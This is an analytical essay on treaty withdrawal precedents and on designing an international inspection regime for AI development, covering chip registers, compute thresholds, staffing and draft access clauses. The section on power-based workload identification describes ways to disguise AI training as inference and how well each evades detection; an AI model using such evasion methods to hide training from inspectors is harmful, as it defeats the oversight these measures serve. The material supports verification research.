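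The American health department (HHS) wrongly said in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would let the WHO order "global lockdowns" and travel restrictions. Experts told FactCheck.org that the claim was "entirely untrue" (*RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*, 2025). Dalton told the British parliament in *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025) that the WHO's recommendations are not binding and that nobody had proposed giving it power over lockdowns or vaccinations.

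A better objection to the procedure is that silence is weak evidence of consent when a government has just changed or has too few officials to read every amendment. The US administration that agreed to the changes in 2024 left office before the deadline, and its successor would have been bound by them if it had done nothing. According to the health department, this would have applied even though the United States was leaving the WHO.

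But the procedure also made it easy for the United States to avoid a duty it did not want, because it could opt out of the new rules with a single letter. Other countries kept them. This is tolerable for a health notice system, which still works if one country stays out of an update. It would be a much more serious problem if the update set the threshold for inspecting AI models and the country that opted out trained most of them.

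The episode also shows that an accurate text may not protect an agency from false claims about its powers, but drafters can make those claims easier to refute. If the agency cannot order a company to do anything, an article could say so, and a health minister or an AI minister could quote it.

### How states leave

A state can usually withdraw from a treaty, and most inspection treaties have a clause that allows it. If a treaty has no such clause, general treaty law lets a state leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give 12 months' notice.

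| Treaty | Notice | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | State must explain the "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | The same |
| WTO agreement | 6 months | None |
| Landmine ban | 6 months | A state at war cannot leave until the war ends |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | Only after four years of being bound by its first limits |

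North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It gave notice on 12 March 1993, during the dispute over its two suspected waste sites. On 11 June, a day before the notice period ended, it suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and said its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

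North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice. Many other governments disagreed. The NPT does not mention suspending a notice, and general treaty law lets a state revoke one before it takes effect, which suggests that the 1993 notice had lapsed and North Korea had to give three months' notice again. This is the better reading, since a notice that a state can pause for almost ten years gives other governments no warning. But this reading only moves the withdrawal date to 10 April 2003, because North Korea did not change its mind.

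Some lawyers go further and argue that a state in breach cannot use the exit clause to escape the consequences. That would be a good rule, but it has little support in the text, which lets each state decide whether its supreme interests are at risk. NPT members have never settled the question. At their meetings, the chair has kept North Korea's nameplate instead of ruling on whether it is still a member. In 2006 the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty, which fits either view of its membership.

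Whether the withdrawal was legally valid matters because North Korea's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it is a party to the NPT. If the withdrawal was valid, North Korea could lawfully refuse to admit inspectors afterwards. In October 2003 it said it had finished extracting plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods. It had produced the rods while it was a party to the treaty, and the IAEA had monitored them until its inspectors had to leave.

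### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Recent departures have been more orderly. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025. These governments gave their six months' notice before leaving, but the notice period gave other members little chance to dissuade them.

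Ukraine could not use the same clause because it was at war, and the clause was meant to stop states from leaving when they most wanted to use mines. Ukraine got around this in July 2025 by telling the UN that it was suspending the landmine treaty instead. Several members objected that the text does not allow suspension.

The United States left the WHO in January 2026 after a year's notice. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on condition that the country paid what it owed for the year. The United States left with dues unpaid. The same month, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN's climate convention. The list did not include the IAEA or the OPCW, which mostly inspect other countries.

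In practice, a notice period restrains only states that care about leaving lawfully. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court immediately, although its statute requires a year's notice.

### Making exit harder to abuse

A longer notice period is the simplest remedy. A year's notice would give other governments time to negotiate or prepare, and inspectors would keep their access until it ended. But a company could train several generations of AI models in a year, so the notice period helps only if inspections continue throughout it.

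Some governments have therefore proposed that a notice to leave the NPT trigger a final round of IAEA inspections. The state could refuse, as North Korea did in 1993, but refusing while still bound by the treaty would be a breach that the Board could report. This would work better if the treaty made the inspections automatic. Under the present rules, the agency would have to ask for a special inspection, which it has avoided doing for three decades.

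The return of supplied equipment is an older idea. The IAEA's Statute lets the agency take back material and equipment it has provided if a state breaks the rules and does not correct the breach. In resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council encouraged exporters to write a similar right into their contracts, covering both breach and withdrawal. Suppliers cannot take back knowledge or equipment that a state built itself, such as the reactor that made North Korea's plutonium. For AI, a supplier could demand the return of chips or stop servicing them, but a state could keep copies of any model it had trained on them.

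Treaties can go further by including duties that survive exit. Under general treaty law, a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left. Such duties can have practical effects, as they did at the International Criminal Court. The Philippines left the court in March 2019, but in March 2025 it arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and handed him over to face charges over killings from before the withdrawal. A new government had fallen out with Duterte, so the case is weaker evidence of what a state will do when its leaders want to protect the accused.

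Some nuclear safeguards also continue after a state withdraws. Under the older IAEA agreements that cover particular facilities, inspectors can keep checking supplied material for as long as it exists. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, proposed that the Security Council decide in advance to extend this to states that leave the NPT while in breach. An AI treaty could similarly let inspectors keep checking any model that a state trained while it was a member. States might accept this more readily than a ban on leaving, because it covers only what they gained under the treaty.

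### Does easy exit make deeper commitments possible?

A serious argument against all these restrictions is that making exit hard may lead to a shallow treaty or none at all. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in 2005 that the right to leave works like insurance, because governments will promise more if they know they can get out when a treaty turns out badly.

The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this argument. Members can leave on 90 days' notice, yet the treaty has the strongest right of inspection on suspicion in any global agreement, and none has left. But they may have stayed because few wanted chemical weapons and because leaving would have looked like an admission of guilt. The NPT is equally easy to leave, and the one state that left did so to build a bomb. The right to leave is most useful to a state that is about to be caught breaking the treaty, and the other members bear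 the resulting risk.

Drafters could let a state in good standing leave on ordinary notice, but delay the start of the notice period for a state with an unanswered inspection request until inspectors had finished. The landmine treaty's wartime clause is a precedent for a conditional exit, though Ukraine's suspension of the treaty shows the limits of such a clause.

Easy exit is most useful when a treaty's rules can change by vote. Under the IMO's charter, a member that gives notice within 60 days that it is leaving because of an amendment is out on the day the amendment takes effect. A government with this right could accept majority decisions on an AI threshold with less fear of being bound by later changes it opposed, and a majority that wanted to keep a leading AI state in the treaty would have a reason to avoid changes that would make it leave.

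## Drafting the powers of an AI inspection agency

An AI agency will be able to inspect only what its treaty names, since judges are unlikely to infer a right of entry that the text doesn't state and would read an ambiguous clause narrowly. A drafter therefore has to know what inspectors would learn from each kind of access and what the owner would fear losing.

| Object | What inspectors could learn | What they might expose |
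|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a country has, where they are and whether any are missing | The scale of military and intelligence computing |
| Data centres | Power supply and cabling, which limit how large a model the site could train | Layouts useful to a saboteur; names of customers |
| Training runs | Whether a company is training a model, by what method and with how much computing | Code and data that rivals could copy |
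| Finished models | What the model can do, including dangerous abilities | The model's weights |
| Company records | How the company divides its computing between research and customers | Business plans and customers' data |
| Staff | Work that left no record, or false records | Anything an employee knows |

Inspectors can count a company's chips without seeing much sensitive information, but they can't tell from the count what the chips are doing. They could assess the danger much more directly by testing the company's models, though this would bring them into contact with its most valuable asset.

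### Why AI has no equivalent of plutonium

Nuclear accounting works because a bomb needs a known minimum amount of a material that is hard to make and easy to weigh. An AI model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so an inspector who finds the weights where they should be still doesn't know who else has them. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs, and the amount falls as methods improve. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present.

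Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI does not suit arms control, which caps the number of weapons and verifies compliance by counting them.

Proposals for inspecting AI development usually rely on counting chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people until they can do so safely. Scher and colleagues argue that leading AI developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. They measure a site's computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A data centre equivalent to 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of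 its size and electricity use, and intelligence services could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. They concede that finding sites below about 100 may be quite difficult.

The draft gives each state 120 days to register its chips by location, type and serial number. The state must then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors confirm its destruction, which stops an owner from reporting working chips as broken and using them elsewhere. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

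Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and few governments recognise as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. The draft suggests copying this arrangement. Without something similar, an AI agency could lose track of most new chips before anyone installed them.

Counting machines works well for large training runs that have not happened yet, but it does much less about finished models. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit the paper proposes. Anyone could download the weights of many of these models, and inspectors cannot recall the downloaded copies.

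### Which nuclear tools carry over

Several of the IAEA's methods would need little change. An operator could declare a data centre's design, and inspectors could check that the cables match the drawings. Seals and cameras could show whether anyone had moved chips between visits. Random selection would work as well for racks of computers as for containers of uranium. Satellites can spot large buildings and the heat they give off.

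Environmental sampling has no real counterpart in AI inspection. A microscopic trace of uranium can reveal work that ended years ago, but a training run leaves no comparable physical trace. Once it is over, inspectors depend on files, logs and people, and the owner has some control over all of them. An AI agency would therefore need continuous monitoring more than the IAEA does.

Material accounting carries over in part. Inspectors could compare the time for which chips were available with the work that the owner recorded:

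*unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − (recorded work + idle time)*

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records of this kind for AI companies. Each entry would give the chip-hours a job used and details such as the chip type, user, model and kind of work. The company would publish the share that went to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent when the company agrees to slow down. They think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

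Whether 6 per cent is good enough depends on the rule. That accuracy would easily show whether a company had cut its research from 66 per cent to 20. But at a site with 100,000 H100s, 6 per cent is 6,000 chips. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues make, each chip can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together, the 6,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that the MIRI draft allows, in two days. Accounting at a large plutonium plant has the same weakness.

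### Telling training from other work by its power use

A treaty that limits training but lets people keep using AI needs a way to tell the two apart. Both run on the same chips, but training changes a model's weights, while inference, the everyday use of a finished model, does not. Ideally, inspectors would check which is happening without reading the owner's files.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether a chip's electricity use shows if it is training an AI model, running one or doing other work. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it trained or ran one of 17 openly available language models, or did one of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy,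 even for models not in its training data. Training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the model's weights, because power use briefly drops.

They then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had been trained only on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth hid short bursts of training, which changed only a small fraction of the weights, among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent of the time when the researchers added a rule to detect the drop in power. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

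The 98 per cent figure may not hold in a real inspection, because the researchers designed the rule for a disguise they already knew about, and a real cheat would look for a new one. They also tested only one chip. Even with an error rate of 3 per cent, inspectors who took one reading from each chip at a 10,000-chip site would get about 300 wrong labels, so they could not accuse anyone on the basis of a single reading.

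An agency's own sensor is more trustworthy than the readings that chips report about themselves, because the owner's software could forge or replay those readings. But somebody has to fit and guard the sensor, which requires regular access to the building. Owners also have a reason to object, because other researchers have used similar signals to work out a model's design and weights. One possible compromise is for a treaty to require a much coarser sensor, since accuracy in the study hardly fell when the researchers kept only one measurement in every 256. Even a coarser sensor might leak some information about the model.

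A meter on a whole site's power supply would be easier to install and would reveal less. It might work because training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, whereas inference varies with users' requests (*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, 2026). *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a method for finding training at a site that has declared only inference, but tests it on simulated data because real measurements were lacking. The method also has to distinguish training from other kinds of computing that look like it. For now, a site meter would be more useful for choosing which sites to inspect than for proving a breach.

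These methods need to be tested in working data centres. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests Australia, which already has 160. The article argues that a country without a leading AI laboratory is a more credible verifier because it has no company to favour and little use for a rival's secrets. It accepts that China would not see Australia, an American ally, as neutral.

### Where to set the limits

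Compute thresholds give inspectors a specific number to check. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone train a model with up to 10²² operations, require approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban training above 10²⁴. Further training of existing models could not exceed 10²³ operations. These limits are very strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly four times the maximum for a new model.

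The draft also requires states to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That figure follows from the training limits, because a state could use any site too small to declare for secret training:

*time to reach the limit = limit ÷ (undeclared chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second)*

| Undeclared H100s | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁶ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
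| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |

A low limit on training forces inspectors to look for very small sites, which are the hardest to find. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, they could ignore sites with fewer than 10,000 H100s, but companies could train far more capable models. If drafters negotiate the training limit separately from the smallest site inspectors must look for, they could end up with a limit that nobody can check. The MIRI draft has a small gap of this kind, because sixteen undeclared H100s would exceed its 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in about ten weeks.

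Any fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, and 16 H100s could train it in under a month. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and chips, which is much more intrusive because inspectors would have to check what people are working on. The alternative is to keep lowering the limit. The draft also allows this by letting the agency's director-general change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

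### Comparing the designs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version of the MIRI draft, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It creates a worldwide agency, while Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China. The table uses the website version, the plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), and the inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose.

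| | MIRI website draft | Trager and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Continuous checks at declared sites; entry to suspected sites within 24 hours | National regulators supervise companies, and an international body checks whether each country meets its standards | Remote monitoring first, then visits to the largest sites and to any that show anomalies |
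| Who decides on a breach | A 15-member council, by majority | The international body, by refusing to certify a country | Left open |
| Penalty | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes | Other countries refuse imports that contain the country's AI, and may stop selling it chips | None proposed |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, with chips removed or disabled | Leaving would presumably cost a country its certificate | None proposed |

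Under the website draft, the five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on the agency's council but no veto. A challenge inspection still needs eight votes in favour. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. The website draft also limits the inspected state to 20 challenge inspections a year and lets it approve the inspectors. A state could use that power to reject the most experienced inspectors, as Iran has done.

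The draft's exit rule would stop a state from leaving with the machines it had built up as a member, which addresses the problem North Korea created. But a government that wants to leave is unlikely to hand over its most valuable computers. If it refuses, the draft allows the use of force, as it does against states that never joined. The force provision is the draft's weakest part legally. It relies on self-defence, but the UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and states disagree about how far it lets them strike first. A group of states also cannot sign away the rights of a country outside their treaty.

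Scher and colleagues give the United States and China much more control. The two countries form the first council and must agree on every decision to act. Anyone training a model above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI also starts with these two countries and expects other countries to join later.

Because the council needs both countries' agreement, a training run does not go ahead if they disagree, which is the safer result. But the council must also approve challenge inspections, so on this wording either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. A drafter could keep joint approval for training runs and let inspections proceed unless both countries object.

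Trager and colleagues suggest certifying countries rather than companies, which would keep foreign inspectors away from company secrets. Their plan borrows from aviation and shipping, and the agency would offer to monitor companies directly for countries that lack the staff. The plan's best idea is to certify a country only if its own laws already bar trade with uncertified countries. Governments usually have to act together to impose a penalty, but this one would apply unless they acted together to stop it.

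Under the plan, a regulator could get excellent audit results and still rely too heavily on the company it supervises, as happened in aviation with the Boeing 737 MAX. The plan also leaves out military AI. Cutting off trade would hurt a small country far more than the United States or China, which have large home markets.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues pay most attention to how an inspection starts. Their monitoring network would combine data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services with whatever companies volunteer. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This is attractive because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The hard part would be agreeing in advance on what counts as an anomaly. Inspectors would chase false alarms if the definition were too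 loose, but cheats could use it to work out what to avoid if it were too narrow.

Martin and Kelly made a further proposal in November 2026. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that governments can limit how companies develop and release leading models, and that outsiders can verify and audit compliance with those limits. If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, a treaty depends more on its inspections than on its penalties, because each side would mainly want to know that the other was complying. Otherwise, inspectors could report cheating accurately without their reports having any effect.

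These designs can be combined. National regulators could collect company records while an international agency counts chips and reads its own meters, which would give the agency a check on regulators that are too close to the companies they oversee. Any treaty with a right of challenge inspection could also include automatic triggers.

### What it would take to inspect 300 data centres

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, or roughly 2.3 for each. Suppose an AI treaty covers 300 data centres. That is not many, given that Australia alone has 160, so the treaty would have to concentrate on the largest. The rest of the estimate depends on these assumptions:

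- A visit takes three inspectors four days, or 12 inspector-days.
- A travelling inspector spends 100 days a year at sites and the rest on travel, training and reports.
- A site with resident inspectors has two on duty every day, and each works 220 days a year.
- Every inspector needs two other staff, such as analysts, technicians and lawyers.

If the agency relied only on visits, inspecting 300 sites an average of 2.3 times a year would take 690 visits. At 12 inspector-days per visit, that is 8,280 inspector-days a year, which would require 83 inspectors. Keeping two resident inspectors at every site all year would take 219,000 inspector-days, which would require 996 inspectors. The middle plan in the table puts resident inspectors at the 30 largest sites and sends visiting inspectors to the other 270.

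Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The lower payroll figure is based on paying everyone $105,000, the middle of the inspectors' range. The higher figure is based on paying inspectors $500,000 and other staff $105,000.

| Plan | Visits a year | Inspector-days | Inspectors | All staff | Annual pay |
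|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits only | 690 | 8,280 | 83 | 249 | $26–59 million |
| Residents at 30 sites, visits to 270 | 621 | 29,352 | 175 | 525 | $55–124 million |
| Residents at all 300 sites | None | 219,000 | 996 | 2,988 | $314–707 million |

The number of sites with resident inspectors affects staffing most. Doubling it from 30 to 60 raises the middle plan from 175 inspectors to 267, while doubling the length of every visit adds about 75. These figures leave out equipment, offices and travel. The visits-only plan needs slightly fewer inspectors than the 100 or so at the OPCW. The continuous checks in the MIRI website draft could need ten times as many, unless cameras and sensors replace most of the inspectors.

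Finding qualified staff would probably be harder than paying them. The higher payroll for the middle plan is about what 4,000 H100s cost in 2025, and a single large data centre may hold many times that number. The website draft cites David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget. Ordinary technicians can count chips and fit meters, but judging training code takes people close to that level, and the agency would be competing with AI companies for them.

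The agency should also avoid the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. Longer careers would also reduce the security risk of inspectors reading one company's code and then taking a job with its rival. Contracts would still need a waiting period before such moves, with pay high enough that people accept it.

### Two access clauses

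A minimum clause would let inspectors check how much computing a country has and roughly how its companies use it. It might read:

1. Each member shall declare every site on its territory whose chips equal 10,000 or more H100s, and shall update the declaration every 90 days.
2. Inspectors may enter a declared site up to three times a year on 48 hours' notice. They may count the chips, check how cables connect them, and install and read a meter on the site's power supply.
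3. Inspectors may see how many hours the chips spent on training, inference and other work. They may not read model weights, training code, training data or customers' data.
4. The owner may cover equipment that inspectors do not need to see. If this prevents a check, the owner must offer another way to complete it, and the inspectors shall report any refusal.
5. The agency may not give orders to a company.

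A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that intelligence services could probably find on their own, so other members would have some chance of noticing a false declaration. The clause could support a training limit of around 10²⁷ operations, but not the limit of 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft, because a site just small enough to escape declaration could reach that in little more than a day.

AI companies would have little reason to oppose this text, since it keeps inspectors away from weights and code. Cloud companies might worry that the records of computing time would reveal what their customers are doing. Most of the resistance would come from armed forces and intelligence agencies, because the duty to declare covers "every site". Exempting all military sites would let a government move its largest training runs into them. A safer concession would exempt a fixed number of chips, such as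 10,000 per country, and let each government decide where to use them. With 10,000 chips, a secret training run would take about three years to reach 10²⁷ operations.

A more intrusive clause would let inspectors examine the models and search for hidden sites:

1. Each member shall declare every site whose chips equal 1,000 or more H100s. Inspectors may live beside the largest sites and enter them at any hour.
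2. Inspectors may attach power sensors to chips that they choose at random.
3. Before a company starts a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors may read the training code at the company's premises. Afterwards they may test the model on the company's computers, and may take away only the results.
4. Inspectors may interview staff in private. No confidentiality agreement shall prevent an answer, but nobody has to give answers that would incriminate them.
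5. If another member asks, or if monitoring detects a signal on a list that members have agreed, inspectors may enter any place within 24 hours, whether or not the member has declared it. The council may stop them only by a three-quarters vote. The host may protect unrelated secrets but may not refuse entry.
6. If the agency reports a danger, the national regulator shall decide within three days whether to halt the training run, and shall publish its reasons.

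Companies would object most to inspectors reading their code, because an inspector could remember a valuable idea and use it elsewhere. Having inspectors read the code on the premises, and recording who saw what, would reduce this risk but not remove it. Companies would have a similar objection to sensors on individual chips. Private interviews would worry governments too, since an engineer may know about military projects. The treaty could limit questions to the training run under inspection. In the United States, entry and interviews would also have to satisfy the constitutional rules on searches and self-incrimination.

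The power to halt training might cause less trouble than it seems, because a national official would make the decision. Governments may still dislike having to publish their reasons, since doing so could embarrass them if they let a dangerous training run continue.

States with secret laboratories would resist the right to enter undeclared sites more than any other part of the clause, and negotiators should be most reluctant to give it up. Model tests and power sensors can partly make up for not reading the code, but nothing else in the clause would get inspectors into a site that a government has hidden.

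## Whether the leading AI states would consent

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had offered to let international inspectors into its AI laboratories. The United States had arranged for outsiders to review American models, but only at home and with the companies' agreement. China had founded an international AI organisation that seems to have no power to inspect anyone.

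### What Washington and Beijing had agreed to

On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he said the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. A government that believes it is ahead has little reason to accept limits, although it might still want to know how fast its rival is catching up.

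The same administration was already setting up reviews of its own. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares it to a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked in January 2025. On 29 September, a week after the UN speech, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

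The US government therefore accepts that outsiders should examine American laboratories, but it rejects giving a foreign body authority over them. So far, it has not made the examination compulsory.

China has been much keener on international institutions. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Iran and Vietnam signed two weeks later. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, Xinhua reported. Russia published its acceptance on 18 November, according to the state news agency Sputnik.

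Official accounts of the agreement describe a body for cooperation. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Xinhua reported in July that the organisation would prioritise training and technology for developing countries, and that membership would not place "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development. None of these accounts mentions inspectors, findings of breach or penalties. A body with only these functions could not infer a right to enter a data centre, for the same reasons that the World Health Organization could not infer a power to ask about the legality of nuclear weapons. Its members would have to amend the agreement to grant that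 right.

WAICO also promises not to restrict anybody, which counts against one of its critics' claims. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, argue that China wants international limits because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also describe WAICO as a rival to Western institutions that lets Beijing shape the rules and spread technology to its partners, which fits its published functions much better.

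### What the companies asked for

The leading American AI companies have asked for more international control than their government wants. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in the most advanced AI development, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible.

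In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a more specific body, a forum led by the United States in which governments and independent experts would set standards and assess risks (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Countries and companies that joined and followed the rules would get access to the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can refuse to certify an aircraft.

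Altman and Amodei took their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Both said that their companies would slow the release of new models if they saw a threat, and that a few companies should not set the limits alone. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since the two men first called for the industry to "pace the frontier".

These promises leave each company to decide when to slow down, and no company can consent to a treaty for its country. Their support still matters, because the Senate would be unlikely to approve an AI treaty that the largest AI companies opposed. Unlike the chemical manufacturers that backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, AI companies do not face trade restrictions if their country stays out, so they may stop supporting a treaty once they see what inspectors would ask for.

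### Would inspection give away secrets?

Governments and companies both fear what an inspector might learn. Dodge and Hochberg add that a state that obeyed the rules would lose more than one that didn't. In their account of Cold War arms control, a state that ignored the rules learned about the other side's weapons, while the state that obeyed them fell behind. They also argue that proprietary models make effective verification impossible.

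Whether the leading AI states would consent depends on what the inspectors want to see. Counting chips reveals little. Testing a model on its owner's computers reveals more, but companies already allow some of this. PPC Land reports that the European Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Anthropic said in April 2026 that a preview version of the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. So a company has been willing to give a foreign public body access to one of its most sensitive models, although using a model reveals far less than reading its weights or code.

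OpenAI also wants American law to require independent technical assessments. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the company would prefer federal rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. An assessor with that access could leak as much as an international inspector. The remaining objection, about inspectors' nationality and loyalty, is serious. American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop, and China would have good reason to expect the same from an AI inspectorate.

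Secrecy is therefore a much better argument against letting foreign inspectors read training code than against letting them count chips.

### Would the strongest states exempt themselves?

The leading nuclear states consented to a safeguards system that requires inspections of other members but makes their own voluntary. The United States and China could offer the rest of the world a similar bargain over AI.

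For nuclear weapons, the exemption was unfair but still useful, because the treaty's main purpose was to stop more countries from acquiring them. An AI agency with the same exemption could stop smaller countries from training dangerous models, but it would have no authority over the two countries most likely to train them first. It might also struggle to recruit members. According to Xinhua, WAICO's members are committed to sovereign equality, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that lets some countries inspect others without being inspected themselves.

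The nuclear powers have not always exempted themselves, though. New START let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's missiles, bombers and warheads up to 18 times a year. In return for opening its own forces to inspection, each side got to see the other's, which the IAEA could not offer. An exemption for the United States and China seems likely if they are asked to open their AI work to the world in general, but less likely if each can see what the other is doing.

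### Is AI too general to restrict?

Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to find missing from an inventory. They conclude that states are competing over chips, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that none of these is open to inspection or a ceiling. (A footnote credits Anthropic's model Claude with writing most of the section in which this argument appears.)

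But they also want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and to control even the chips already in circulation. It is hard to see how officials could do that if nobody can keep track of chips. Denying chips does differ from inspecting them, since an exporting country can stop shipments at a few factories and ports, while inspectors have to get into a rival's buildings. But export controls have had gaps too. Dodge and Hochberg cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and a review of tender documents that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking the chips through cloud services. Any doubts these cases raise about inspection also apply to denial.

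Chemicals also had too many ordinary uses to ban outright, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them only for certain purposes. An AI treaty could likewise restrict large training runs and dangerous capabilities while allowing ordinary uses such as drafting legal briefs. But it could not control how a government used a model once it had one. A state that wants to stop its rival from using AI for cyberattacks or military targeting would gain very little from a treaty that checks how companies train models.

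### Would a rival cheat?

The argument about cheating rests partly on differences between legal systems. Dodge and Hochberg write that American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

This is partly right. The Soviet Union did cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, although that treaty had no inspectors. But better inspectors would not have helped with Germany because, as Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge, the other governments knew about its violations and lacked the will to act.

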